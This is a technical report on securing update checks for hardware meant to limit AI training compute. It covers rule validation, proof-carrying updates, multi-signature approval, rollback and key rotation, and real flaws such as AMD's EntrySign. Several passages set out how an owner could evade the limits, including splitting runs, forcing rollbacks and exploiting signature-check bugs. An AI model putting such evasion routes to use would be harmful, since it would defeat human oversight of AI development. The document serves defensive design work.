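*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) avoids the problem by removing the interpreter. A tool turns each access rule into C code, and a computer checks that code. This works only for a narrow set of rules, and for a safety device it would mean sending program code again, though the tool would write it. The paper compares its method with Cedar and concludes that neither eliminates trust and "both relocate it".

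### Checking a rule file before accepting it

Cedar's designers limited the language so that tools could check its rules before use. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a prohibition always overrides a permission. The language has no general loops, so every decision finishes.

Whoever writes Cedar rules can also supply a schema that lists the facts a rule may refer to and the type of each, such as number or text. A validator rejects any rule that refers to a fact outside the schema or compares a number with text, and it warns about any rule that could never apply. A schema for the example device might include a run's operation count, its workload type and the date of the last inspection. The device's build tools would have to confirm that the program supplies all of these, since CrowdStrike's definitions file,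 also a kind of schema, was wrong.

Validators can have bugs too. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Headley and colleagues (2024) report that they found four bugs in Cedar's validator while proving it correct. Randomised testing, which included comparing the production code with a mathematical model, helped them find 21 more in various parts of Cedar.

A rule can pass every type check and still permit too much. To catch this, Cedar can compare an old ruleset with a new one. It translates both into a logical formula that is true for any request that only one of them permits. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then either finds such a request or shows that none exists. In Cutler and colleagues' example, someone rewrites the rule that stops interns from creating lists in a to-do-list service. The solver finds that under the new version an intern can no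 longer see the lists he already owns. In their experiments, this kind of analysis took 75 milliseconds on average.

This comparison covers every possible request, including those that no one thought to test. *AutoCedar* (2026) explains that the solver can also check for inclusion, meaning that the new ruleset permits nothing the old one refused. Approvers could require any update to the example device to pass this check if the update's author describes it as a tightening. An update that only cut the limit to 5 × 10^25 operations would pass. If it also quietly exempted weather simulations, the solver would produce a counterexample, such as a weather simulation of 2 × 10^26 operations that the old rules would have halted.

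The comparison does not cover the program that supplies the facts, so it would miss new firmware that counts low-precision operations at half their value.

An inclusion check could also give owners some lasting protection. In David "davidad" Dalrymple's original vision for flexHEG, each ruleset would restrict later ones, so that no update could, for example, make devices start reporting information to the authorities. A device could implement part of this by checking every new ruleset against a permanent outer one and rejecting any that went beyond it. Petrie and colleagues think key parts of Dalrymple's vision are probably infeasible for the first versions of flexHEG.

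One practical obstacle is that the solver would be far too large to add to the trusted component of a small device. Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, according to *bpf* (Sun, 2025), a proposed set of changes to the Linux kernel.

### Updates that carry their own proof

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, keeps the solver off the device, since finding a proof may take a long search. The device has a fixed safety policy, and whoever sends new code must attach a proof that the code obeys it. The device derives from the code what the proof must establish, then checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones.

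The device does not have to trust the sender, because a faulty proof, or a proof about some other program, will fail the check. Rice's theorem does not rule out this approach, because the device never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. It can refuse any update that lacks a valid proof, even if the update is harmless.

The manifest, the signed description of an update, can include the proof. *Firmware Secure Updates Meet Formal Verification* (Tacchella, Beozzo and colleagues, 2026) adds a list of proofs to SUIT, a standard manifest format for small networked devices. Each entry contains a proof, the language it is written in, the property it proves and the software components it covers. If any proof fails, the device rejects the update, even if its signature is valid. The researchers want this second check because signing keys leak, and they cite past exposures at Nvidia,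 Samsung and the computer maker MSI.

Tacchella and colleagues consider three properties in detail. The first is that the update's settings obey a security policy. The second is that the update leaves the program's possible execution paths unchanged. The third is a looser version of the second that allows new paths as long as the old ones remain, which would suit a repair that adds a check for overlong messages. However, an update that gave one customer a path around the operation counter might also satisfy the third property.

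This scheme requires more trust than Necula and Lee's. Tacchella and colleagues point out that a dishonest firmware author could attach correct proofs that have nothing to do with the update. They therefore have a separate "proof author" produce the proofs independently and sign them with a different key, so an attacker would have to compromise two processes. A device too weak to check proofs can send them to a server, but the server then becomes part of the trusted component. The manifest can forbid this by requiring the device to check the proofs itself, which would suit a data centre with no outside connection.

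### Flaws in the checker

For years, Linux has had a feature called eBPF that lets users load small programs into the kernel, for instance to monitor network traffic. Before a program runs, a component called the verifier must establish that it uses memory safely and will finish.

The verifier has often been wrong. Tenable's *CVE-2023-2163* (2023) describes a flaw that made it mark unsafe paths through a program as safe, so an accepted program could read and write any kernel memory. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* reports 27 previously unknown bugs, found by automatically checking 16 versions of the kernel. According to LWN, a Linux news site, one developer counted at least 73 bug fixes between versions 6.3 and 6.13, including only changes confined to the verifier's main file.

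Even a perfect verifier would not make eBPF secure. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming et al., 2026) found that the largest group of vulnerabilities lay in the runtime, where accepted programs interact with the rest of the kernel. Some users also want the kernel to load only approved programs, even though the verifier checks them all. Alden (2025) reports that Linux 6.18 added support for this. Safety hardware would also need signatures to show that new rules are approved, in addition to proofs.

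The verifier also rejects some safe programs because its analysis is imprecise. Suppose a program writes u bytes into an 800-byte space and then writes at most 800 − u bytes after them. The second write can never go past byte 800. But the verifier treats u and 800 − u as unrelated numbers, each between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

Sun's November 2025 proposal sends such cases to a solver outside the kernel. The kernel describes the safety requirement and the conditions under which the program reaches the doubtful step. The solver must prove that the requirement holds whenever those conditions do, and a checker in the kernel, about 5,000 lines long, examines the proof. With this addition, Linux could accept 403 of 512 previously rejected programs. The largest proofs, at around 8 megabytes, took up to about three seconds to check.

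Even this much smaller checker had serious flaws. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, found 13 bugs while trying to describe it formally. For some kinds of step, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the proof stated, and in Sun's test files 7.2% of steps went unchecked. Another bug involved a rule of algebra that holds for ordinary integers but can fail in a computer, where a product too large for the available bits wraps round to a different number. The fix was to require enough bits for the product. A single false step can create a contradiction, from which anything can be "proved", including that a dangerous program is safe. Cai and colleagues confirmed that a kernel with the faulty checker accepted forged proofs.

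They then wrote a replacement, Keel, in about 6,600 lines of C. Computer-checked proofs establish that Keel accepts only valid arguments, never misuses memory, and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. The researchers used AI tools to develop these proofs, the largest of which is 52,398 lines long. Keel was 1.3 times as fast overall as the checker it replaced.

Keel comes closest to what approvers would want from sending rules as data. It stores its 164 algebraic rules in a table, separate from the program. Cai and colleagues proved once that if every rule in the table is sound, every step that uses the table is sound too. Anyone adding a rule therefore has to prove only that the new rule is sound. The researchers added 13 rules with 633 lines of proof, without changing any C functions.

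Keel's guarantee still depends on the C compiler, a formal description of computer arithmetic, and the part of the verifier that states what each proof must establish.

In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, Fink (2026) proposes moving the search for proofs entirely out of the kernel. A program with a loop would arrive with a statement that should be true on every pass. The kernel would check that the statement is true at the start, that each pass keeps it true, and that it implies every memory access is safe. Fink's prototype handles only some eBPF programs so far. *VEP* describes a similar way to split the work, but programmers have to annotate their code to help the tool. According to Cai and colleagues, an earlier project, ExoBPF, produced very large proofs and has ended.

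Fink regards the safety policy as a central unsolved problem. It must cover everything an eBPF program may touch, and it must change as Linux changes. A safety device that checked new rules against a fixed policy would have the same problem when that policy needed revision.

### Valid rules that miss their purpose

No check of this kind can show that a rule does what its writers intended. A rule in Keel's table is correct if the two sides of an equation are always equal, but there is no such test for a rule about AI training. AutoCedar uses a language model to write access rules and checks them against a target derived from reviewed documents. If the reviewers misunderstood what they needed, rules that repeat their mistake would pass the check.

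A developer could stop a training run just short of the example device's limit of 10^26 operations, save the model, and load it as the starting point for a "new" run. Ten such runs would add up to nearly 10^27 operations without any of them breaking the rule as written. The rule would still pass a type check, and a proof could still establish that the device halts every run at exactly the right count. Petrie and Aarne anticipate this loophole and suggest delaying outside data by about three months unless an auditor has approved it. They estimate that this would stretch the ten runs over at least 30 months.

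## What must the device check before it installs an update?

Before a device runs a new ruleset, it must check that the ruleset comes from someone with authority over the device, isn't out of date, and is meant for that model of chip. A ruleset can pass a type check and come with a valid proof without meeting any of these conditions. Arm's *Programming model*, part of the chip designer's standard for firmware updates, describes an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution". A weakness in the checks therefore lets an attacker run code on the device too.

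### From build to first start

Suppose the example device runs version 8 of its firmware, and version 9 fixes the code that mishandles overlong messages. The developers compile version 9 into a binary file. A tool writes a manifest that contains the binary's hash, its version number, the device model it is for, and the date after which nobody should install it. Each approver examines the update and signs the manifest. Because the manifest contains the binary's hash, each signature covers both files.

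The files can travel by any route, including a USB stick carried into a data centre with no internet connection. If someone alters them on the way, the device's checks fail. An attacker who controls the distribution server can at worst stop the files from arriving.

The device first checks the signatures on the manifest, then whether the manifest applies to this device. If both checks pass, it fetches the binary, installs it, and compares its hash with the one in the manifest. At the next start-up, secure boot checks the new firmware again before running it. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) gives this order for the SUIT manifest. It requires the signature check to come before the device acts on any part of the manifest, so that strangers cannot feed arbitrary input to the code that interprets it.

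### Counting the signatures

Petrie and Aarne provide a short routine for k-of-n approval in flexHEG. It receives the firmware binary, a list of signatures labelled with the signers' names, a table of authorised signers and their public keys, and the number k. It hashes the binary, then goes through the signatures in turn. It skips a signature if the named signer is not in the table or has already been counted. Otherwise it checks the signature against the hash and counts the signer if the signature is valid. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches k, and rejects it if the list ends first.

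On the example device, k is five and the table lists seven approvers, A to G. Suppose an update arrives with valid signatures from five of them, a duplicate from A, and a signature from an unknown party, X.

| Signature | What the routine does | Approvers counted |
|---|---|---|
| A | Checks it and counts A | 1 |
| A again | Skips it, because A already counts | 1 |
| X | Skips it, because X is not in the table | 1 |
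| B, C and D | Checks each one and counts the signer | 4 |
| E | Checks it, counts E and accepts the update | 5 |

Without E's signature, the update would still carry six signatures, but only four would count, so the device would reject it. An attacker also gains nothing by putting a forged signature under A's name at the top of the list. The routine counts a name only after finding a valid signature for it, so A's real signature would still count later.

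However, the routine counts names rather than keys, so someone whose public key was listed in the table under two names could approve twice. The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates, prevents this by using the hash of each public key as its name.

The signature check produces a single yes or no, which an attacker with physical access can try to flip. Petrie and Aarne describe how disturbing the supply voltage during the check can make it pass when it should fail. A common defence is to repeat the important steps and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and take a majority vote. They add that more processors may increase the risk that a compromised one sabotages the chip.

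### What else the approvers need to sign

In the flexHEG routine, approvers sign only the hash of the binary. Petrie and Aarne list an accurate clock and protection against rollback as separate requirements, so they do not present the routine as a complete check. Arm's *Security Risk Assessment* is a useful guide to what else the design must include.

Old versions are the most obvious problem, because their signatures stay valid. If version 9 repairs a flaw in version 8, an owner could still present version 8 with its five signatures, and a routine that checked only signatures would accept it. The device therefore has to check that the new version number is higher than the installed one, and the approvers have to sign the number so that nobody can change it without invalidating their signatures.

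An update may also be genuine but meant for another device. *ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman and colleagues, 2018) points out that a manufacturer might sign updates for several variants of a device with one key. The manufacturer might also issue an update that turns on debugging for a few development units. If the example device accepted the debugging update, its owner might be able to read the secrets inside.

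A signature does not expire on its own. If the approvers sign version 9 in January and discover a serious flaw in it in March, a device that has not yet installed it would still accept it in June. A signed expiry date limits how long the device will accept the update, provided that the device has a clock the owner cannot set back.

Some updates only work in a particular order. Version 10 might convert the device's stored count of operations to a new format, and version 11 might read only that format. A device that went straight from version 9 to version 11 could misread its count as zero. The manifest should therefore list the versions on which an update can be installed. This list is also needed for updates that contain only the differences from the previous version, because applying them to any other version produces a broken program.

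Finally, someone could reuse a signature that an approver made for another purpose, such as signing the hash of a test build to confirm receiving it for an audit. The flexHEG routine could not distinguish that signature from an approval, so the signed data should include a label such as "approval to install on production devices". A label also matters if, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, some parameter changes need fewer signatures than a new system. Otherwise, someone might pass off a full update as a parameter change that needs only four signatures.

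Approvers can cover all of these points by signing a manifest instead of the hash alone. The device must then compare every entry with its own records, and Arm stresses that a trusted component must do this. If the owner's server decided whether the version number was acceptable, signing that number would be useless.

### Signing rules on an offline computer

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes more careful handling of the approvers' keys but leaves similar gaps. It proposes a module that sits between an AI system and the machinery the AI controls, such as a car's steering and brakes, and corrects any command that would break a rule. The rules are data, and the module accepts only signed ones.

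To sign a ruleset, an official plugs a USB key into a computer that is always offline and is switched off between signings. The computer hashes the rules and sends the hash to a chip in the USB key. The chip signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the chip, then returns the signature to the computer. Someone then copies the rules and the signature to the module. The module hashes the rules itself, uses the public key it already holds to check the signature against that hash, and loads the rules if the signature is valid. Wang and colleagues also propose an option to require signatures from any M of N people, such as a majority of a parliament.

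One key signs rules and a different key signs the module's own code, so a signature on a ruleset can never authorise new code. A label in the signed data would achieve the same separation with fewer keys to protect. The procedure has no step for comparing versions, device types or dates, so a module that followed only these steps would load a ruleset from three years ago.

The chip in the USB key also signs whatever hash it receives. If malicious software on the offline computer substituted another file's hash, the official would approve one ruleset and sign another. Wang and colleagues rely on a security chip in the computer to ensure that only genuine software runs there. Requiring five approvers with separate computers would help, but less if all five used the same signing program.

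Wang and colleagues also give a formal proof that an AI system cannot break the mechanism. The proof assumes that attacks come only through software and networks, but the example device is in its potential attacker's building.

### Dividing authority among several roles

The Update Framework deals with old files and stolen keys more thoroughly. It grew out of work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, which are programs that install and update software. It divides signing authority among four roles, each with its own keys and minimum number of signatures.

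| Role | What it signs | Which attack it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Continued use of a stolen key, by replacing it |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file | Substituting a different file |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the lists that targets signs | Mixing files from different releases |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, signed again at short intervals | Withholding new files by presenting old ones as current |

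On the example device, the seven approvers would hold the targets keys. The device would check the root list first, then the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets list and finally the update itself. At each stage, it would reject a file that had expired or had a lower version number than the copy it already held, which would stop an attacker from replaying old files. It would also limit the size of each download so that nobody could overwhelm it with an endless file.

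Mixing files from different releases can be dangerous even when every file is genuine. Suppose a new program counts each low-precision operation as half an operation, and the approvers release it with a ruleset that halves the limit from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25. Low-precision runs still stop after 10^26 operations. But an owner who installed the new program with the old ruleset could run 2 × 10^26 low-precision operations. A signed snapshot lets the device detect that the two files were not released together.

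An automated server has to renew the timestamp, so the timestamp key must stay online, where it is easier to steal. An attacker could use it to make an old snapshot look current but not to approve a new file. The more powerful root keys should be kept offline. If attackers steal fewer root keys than are needed to sign a new root list, the remaining holders can replace the stolen ones. The Update Framework describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible" if attackers steal enough to sign one, and advises assuming that they have already taken over the affected machines.

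An attacker who briefly controls the signing keys can release a file with a very high version number, so that devices reject later genuine updates as old. In The Update Framework, devices recover by deleting their stored timestamp and snapshot files when the root role replaces the keys for those files. A version counter in tamper-resistant memory can't go back down, so safety hardware would need to limit how far a single update can raise it.

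The framework assumes that the person running the device wants updates, which is its main limitation here. It provides for detecting when a device cannot get them, but leaves the response to whoever built the update system. In the example, a warning would go to the same owner who had unplugged the cable, so the device has to act on its own. The 90-day lifetime is meant to make it do so. Even owners with no reason to resist updates can be slow to install them. Tacchella and colleagues cite a survey of 1.06 million internet-connected devices whose firmware was on average 19.2 months old.

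Asokan and colleagues add that The Update Framework gives no proof that a device has installed an update. In their design, the device confirms the installation to a local controller, which can also restrict updates to a maintenance window. A data-centre operator would welcome this restriction, since a restart in the middle of a training run is expensive. But an operator who could keep postponing the window could refuse the update.

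### A manifest made of instructions

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, gives these checks a standard form in its SUIT manifest. Moran and colleagues observe that nearly all updates consist of a few simple operations: copying data, transforming it, comparing a hash, comparing a setting and running code. A SUIT manifest is therefore a short script made up of "conditions", which test something without changing the device, and "directives", which change something.

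For version 9 of the example firmware, the script might check the device's manufacturer and model, confirm that the expiry date has not passed, fetch the binary, verify its hash, and copy it into place. If a condition fails, the device normally stops. Each manifest also has a sequence number, and the device must reject any manifest whose number is lower than that of its current manifest. Running the same manifest on two devices should leave both in the same state, which matters when thousands of devices have to combine their counts.

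The manifest can hold a description for human readers, which the device does not need. The signed part contains only the description's hash, so someone can remove the text to save space without invalidating the signatures. The approvers could use the description to explain every rule change.

The format would need somewhat stricter rules for safety hardware. It can carry several signatures, but the draft requires only one, so the example device would have to add the five-of-seven check itself. The draft also permits a device to fall back to the next most recent valid manifest if the latest one fails. An owner who could make version 9 fail would then get version 8 back, along with its flaw. Moran and colleagues acknowledge that falling back does not suit every device, and that a secure processor may need to refuse to start instead.

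SUIT was also still unfinished in 2026. The IETF published the general architecture in 2021 and a description of the information a manifest should contain in 2022, both as informational documents. The manifest format itself reached its 37th draft in June 2026. In early September, the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* listed it as approved and awaiting publication, delayed by a reference to another unpublished document. *Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026), an extension that gives authors, distributors and operators finer control over installation, was still under review. Arm's *PSA Certified Firmware Update API 1.0* (2025) standardises the functions that software calls to install an update, and has been final since September 2025. It does not prescribe a manifest format, so a device could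 use it with SUIT.

Besides proofs, Tacchella and colleagues would add to the SUIT manifest a list of every software component in the update, with its version. Before checking the proofs, the device would reject any update that contains a component known to be vulnerable. Someone would have to keep the device's list of known vulnerabilities current, which would require another kind of update.

### Installing without breaking the device

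A device can check an update correctly and still install something else. If the update file sits in memory that the owner's server can write to, the server can replace it between the check and the installation. Arm's remedy is to copy the file into protected memory first, then check that copy and install from it. If the device checked the original and then copied it, the server could still replace the file before the copy was made.

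The installation can also fail. If one device in a thousand failed to restart after an update, a training run on 12,900 accelerators would lose about 13 of them, each in a sealed enclosure that nobody can open without destroying it. Arm's design therefore keeps two storage slots, and the current firmware runs from one while the device writes the new version to the other. When the new version is complete, it becomes a candidate, and a separate command starts the installation. If an update has several parts that depend on one another, the device can wait to install them until all are ready.

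After restarting, the device runs the new version on trial and keeps the old one. If the software accepts the new version, the change becomes permanent. If the software rejects it, or the device restarts before the software accepts it, the device goes back to the old version.

The device should raise the version counter only after the trial succeeds. If the example device raised it to 9 before starting version 9, and version 9 then crashed, the counter would block a return to version 8, leaving the device with no version it could run. Raising the counter late avoids this but leaves version 8 usable during the trial.

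A hostile owner can exploit that. Trusted Firmware's *Threat Model for TF-A with PSA FWU or TBBR FWU support*, which covers open-source firmware for Arm processors, describes an attacker who alters the status record so that new firmware always runs on trial and the counter never rises. Software cannot prevent this, so the hardware has to protect the record. The example device's owner could bring version 8 back each time without altering the record, by cutting the power during every trial.

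Safety hardware can limit this by allowing only a few trials before it stops the accelerator, or by letting version 8 expire on schedule regardless. In Arm's interface, the program that delivers the update also gives the command to accept or reject it after the trial, and on many devices that program is outside the trusted component. On the example device, the guarantee processor should make this decision itself, after testing whether the new version can read the stored count, exchange messages with its neighbours and check a signature, which it must be able to do to install its own replacement.

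Power can also fail while the device is copying files. Moran and colleagues require that a device be able to resume or repeat an interrupted update, and they describe several ways to do this. The device can keep a separate recovery program or a journal of completed steps in permanent memory, or the manifest's author can write it so that repeating any part does no harm. On a safety device, repeating a step must also not reset the operation count to zero or count the same work twice.

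Much of this corresponds to the *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in May 2018. The *Guidelines* aim to protect firmware and important data from unauthorised change, detect any corruption that still occurs, and recover a sound copy. Signature checks on updates provide the protection, start-up checks provide the detection, and the spare copy allows recovery. On safety hardware, the recovery copy needs the same version check as any update, or an owner could deliberately corrupt the current firmware to bring back an older version.

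Arm's threat analysis does not cover attackers who open the chip or block updates altogether. Those omissions are reasonable for the small processors it addresses, but an owner of safety hardware might try both attacks.

### Replacing keys

Approvers will retire, lose their keys and occasionally have them stolen, so the device needs a way to change its table of authorised signers. The Update Framework requires a new root list to carry enough signatures under the old list to show that the change is authorised, and enough under the new list to show that the new keys work. The second requirement prevents a typing error in the new list from locking everyone out.

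If the example device used this method to replace only G's key, signatures from A to E would satisfy both the old list and the new one. Replacing all seven keys at once would take ten signatures, five from the old keys and five from the new ones. Each list must also have a version number exactly one higher than the previous list's, so a device that spent three years in a warehouse would have to fetch and check every list it missed, in order.

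That device would also still trust the old keys when someone first switched it on. A thief who had collected five retired keys could give it a false next list and take control. Approvers therefore have to destroy retired keys or guard them for as long as any device might still accept them.

### Signatures that a quantum computer could not forge

Wang and colleagues argue that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break well-designed cryptography only by trying every key. They calculate that, for a 256-bit key, this would take about 10^47 years even with eight billion people each contributing a powerful processor. But the signature methods they name rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of related problems with elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could solve those problems with Shor's algorithm, which works out the private key from the public one without trying every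 key.

In May 2025, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than a million imperfect qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in under a week. No such computer existed at the time. A 2019 estimate he co-wrote was 20 million qubits. Petrie and Aarne suggest that progress in AI might bring such machines sooner.

Official deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant signatures fall within the likely life of safety hardware. In 2022 the US National Security Agency set 2030 as the deadline for national-security systems to sign firmware only with quantum-resistant methods. In a 2024 draft, NIST proposed disallowing quantum-vulnerable signature methods entirely after 2035. A device that went on sale in 2028 with only an elliptic-curve check in read-only memory would reach the first deadline after two years.

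NIST standardised two general-purpose replacements in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Both produce much larger signatures. Five signatures take up 320 bytes with a common elliptic-curve scheme, about 16.5 kilobytes with a mid-strength version of ML-DSA, and about 39 kilobytes with the most compact version of SLH-DSA. These sizes are trivial for a data centre, but they give the start-up code more input to handle.

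NIST approved two simpler hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, in 2020. Both are built from keys that can each safely sign only one message. The private key is a set of secret numbers, the public key is calculated by hashing them repeatedly, and each signature reveals some of the intermediate results. Signing two different messages with the same key may reveal enough for someone to forge a signature on a third. LMS and XMSS combine many of these one-time keys under a single public key, and the signer must record which ones have been used.

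This record, called the state, is the schemes' main weakness. If an approver's signing machine breaks and a technician restores a backup from last month, the machine may reuse a one-time key. An approver should therefore keep a spare machine with different one-time keys instead of a backup.

A modest LMS key can make 1,024 signatures. An approver who signed one update every 90 days would take about 250 years to use them up, but an authority that signed a separate 90-day licence for each of 12,900 accelerators would run out of signatures during the first round. These schemes suit firmware approval well, while a licensing service would need a larger key, a different scheme, or one signature that covers many licences.

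All of these methods sign a hash, so requiring five signatures does not protect against a broken hash function. If a dishonest developer could construct a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash, the approvers' signatures on the harmless file would also be valid for the malicious one.

### Changing the signature algorithm

The device needs a way to replace its algorithms because nobody knows which ones will last. The IETF calls this ability essential in a draft on algorithms for SUIT.

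But an attacker can also exploit the mechanism for changing the algorithm. If an update can specify how the device should check it, an attacker will specify the weakest method the device still accepts. The device should therefore take the algorithm from its own table of keys and ignore any other choice in the file. The update that introduces a new algorithm must carry signatures that the device can check with the old one, so it has to be installed before anyone can forge those signatures. After that, the device can no longer tell the approvers' replacement from an attacker's.

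During the changeover, approvers can sign each update with both algorithms. The SUIT format allows this, and Moran and colleagues mention the move to post-quantum signatures as a use for it. The device must then require both signatures. If it accepted either one alone, an attacker would need to break only the weaker algorithm.

Requiring both the old and the new signature also protects the device if the newer method turns out to be flawed. Rainbow, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, reached the final round of NIST's competition. Then, in 2022, Ward Beullens showed that an ordinary laptop could break its smallest version in a weekend. A device that had switched to Rainbow alone would have been easier to attack than one that had kept its old algorithm.

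At some point the device should permanently stop relying on the old algorithm, or an attacker could switch it back. The device then can't return to the old algorithm if the new one fails. A hash-based check in read-only memory could serve as a last resort, because it needs little beyond the hash function that the start-up code already contains. It would let the approvers replace a broken update verifier, with the same benefits and risks as the rescue path on IBM's card.

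## How have update checks failed in deployed hardware?

In 2025, researchers published serious flaws in the update checks of AMD's processors and Supermicro's servers, both widely used. Both companies relied on RSA signatures, and the flaws were in how the devices determined what a signature covered. The RSA calculation itself worked as designed, and the attacks required neither a stolen signing key nor a quantum computer.

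### AMD's microcode check

A processor's microcode is the layer of instructions that controls how its circuits carry out each command in a program. The factory stores a first version in read-only memory. AMD fixes flaws found later by issuing patches, which the motherboard's firmware or the operating system loads during start-up. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* notes that a patch lasts only until the machine restarts, so the machine must reload it each time.

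The chip is supposed to accept only patches that AMD has signed. Each patch comes with AMD's public key. The chip hashes this key and compares the result with a stored value, then hashes the patch and checks AMD's signature against that hash. Five researchers at Google discovered that neither step used a real hash function, a flaw that became known as EntrySign.

AMD had used CMAC, a message authentication code. Two parties who share a secret key use such a code to protect their messages. The sender calculates a short tag from the message and the key, and the recipient repeats the calculation to check that the tag matches. Nobody without the key can produce the right tag. But anyone with the key can reverse CMAC's encryption steps and construct a second message with the same tag. This does no harm between two parties who trust each other, since either could tag any message anyway. A hash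 function, in contrast, has to prevent attackers from finding two messages with the same result, even when they know every detail of the calculation.

Every AMD chip needs the CMAC key to check a patch, so anyone who extracts the key from one chip can forge patches for all the others that share it. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's examples of possible ways to extract it, including reading the chip's memory with an electron microscope and measuring its power use during a check. The researchers obtained the key from an old Zen 1 processor and recognised it as an example key from NIST's publication on CMAC. AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4. With this key, the researchers could make a different public key that passed for AMD's and a malicious patch that matched AMD's signature on a genuine one.

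Security specialists disagreed about which mistake was worse. The pseudonymous Solar Designer blamed the misuse of CMAC and thought the example key a natural choice for engineers who didn't realise that it had to be secret. Bachmeyer (2025) replied that the engineers should have realised this from the word "key", and that a plain hash would have sufficed if secrecy didn't matter. Google's analysis supports Solar Designer. A random key would have taken the researchers more effort, but AMD would still have had to put it in every chip.

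An attacker needs administrator rights to exploit EntrySign. Administrators can usually do almost anything on a machine already, but AMD's SEV-SNP feature encrypts a cloud customer's virtual machine so that even the server's administrator cannot read it. Forged microcode could defeat this protection. According to heise's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*, Google uses AMD's encryption to protect its users' passkeys when it synchronises them between devices. Google's researchers demonstrated the flaw with a patch that made the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time, which would make encryption keys based on those numbers easy to guess.

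The owner of AI safety hardware would be in the same position as that administrator. There is no sign that anyone has used EntrySign in a real attack. MiTAC's *Security Center* (2025), a server maker's list of advisories, repeats AMD's statement that it had received no reports of such attacks.

### Why the repair came through motherboard makers

AMD's repair replaced CMAC with a secure hash function. But the flawed check is in the processor's read-only memory, so AMD could not remove it from chips it had already sold. The machine has to patch the check each time it starts, before anyone can load forged microcode. AMD arranged this by updating its secure processor, a small separate core that starts before the main ones.

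The secure processor loads its firmware from a memory chip on the motherboard, and each motherboard maker prepares and releases that firmware for its own products. An operating system update runs too late to fully fix the vulnerability, so *Xen Security Notice 2 (CVE-2024-35347) AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Cooper, 2025) called a firmware update "the only complete fix".

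Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December, 83 days later. The manufacturers then had to adapt and test it. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) lists the fixed firmware version for each of 38 motherboards or groups of motherboards. Pagani (2025), in *Binarly Tracking Updates for CVE-2024-56161*, reported on 13 February that only Dell, HPE, MSI and ASUS had released updates, and that these covered a small fraction of devices. In April AMD added Zen 5 to its list of affected processors, so the flaw affected every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5.

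A repair that passes through so many companies is also hard to keep secret. In January 2025, ASUS listed the fix in its release notes for a motherboard update before AMD or Google had announced anything. ASUS deleted the mention within a day or so, but Tavis Ormandy, one of the researchers, had already pointed it out on a public mailing list.

Suppose the example device's approvers learned of a similar flaw just after renewing a version for another 90 days. If the repair took as long as AMD's, they would have seven days left to test it and install it on every accelerator. If they took longer, they would have to either renew a version they knew to be unsafe or let every accelerator stop.

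Machines that never received the repair gradually lost access to other updates, because AMD's newer patches use a signature format that the old check can't verify. In October 2025 AMD released an additional patch for some of these machines, with the last microcode that the old check accepts. Solar Designer pointed out in a reply to Cooper's notice that these machines would get no microcode updates after that. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that on an older version of Linux, trying to load the new format can return the machine to the microcode its motherboard came with. Ubuntu lists 13 changes to the Linux kernel, spread over six releases, for the transition.

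Reinstalling the old motherboard firmware undoes the repair. At the next start, nothing patches the check in read-only memory, so the processor again accepts forged microcode. Pagani adds that old microcode also brings back other flaws AMD has since fixed. A customer can use attestation to tell whether a server has the repair, but the administrator decides which firmware to install.

While waiting for repaired firmware, the developers of Linux and Xen, a program that runs virtual machines on a server, made their software compare each microcode patch with a list of hashes of genuine ones. This blocks forged patches only if the machine isn't already compromised. Cooper's *x86/ucode* later made Xen skip the comparison on machines with repaired firmware, so that nobody would have to maintain the list forever, but warned that "all bets are off" if malicious microcode had loaded before Xen started.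 In June 2026 Cooper had to correct the workaround because one part of the code still applied the comparison to Zen 6 processors, which don't need it.

### Supermicro's management controllers

A server usually contains a small second computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators monitor, restart and reinstall the server remotely. Someone who takes over this controller can take over the whole server and keep control after the owner reinstalls the main operating system. The controller has its own firmware, which administrators update by uploading a file.

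*Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how Supermicro's controllers checked an uploaded firmware file. The controller took Supermicro's public key from the firmware it was already running and the signature from the uploaded file. It then read a table in the file that listed the file's regions and showed which were signed. It hashed the signed regions one after another and checked the signature against the result.

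The controller thus relied on the table before authenticating it, so whoever prepared the file could choose what the controller hashed. An attacker could place a complete copy of Supermicro's genuine code in the file where it would never run, and write a table that made the controller hash that copy. The signature would match, and the controller would install the attacker's code.

Requiring more signatures would not have helped. If the example device used such a table, a malicious file could include a genuine copy of version 9 with all five approvers' signatures. The device would count five valid signatures and then run something that none of the approvers had seen.

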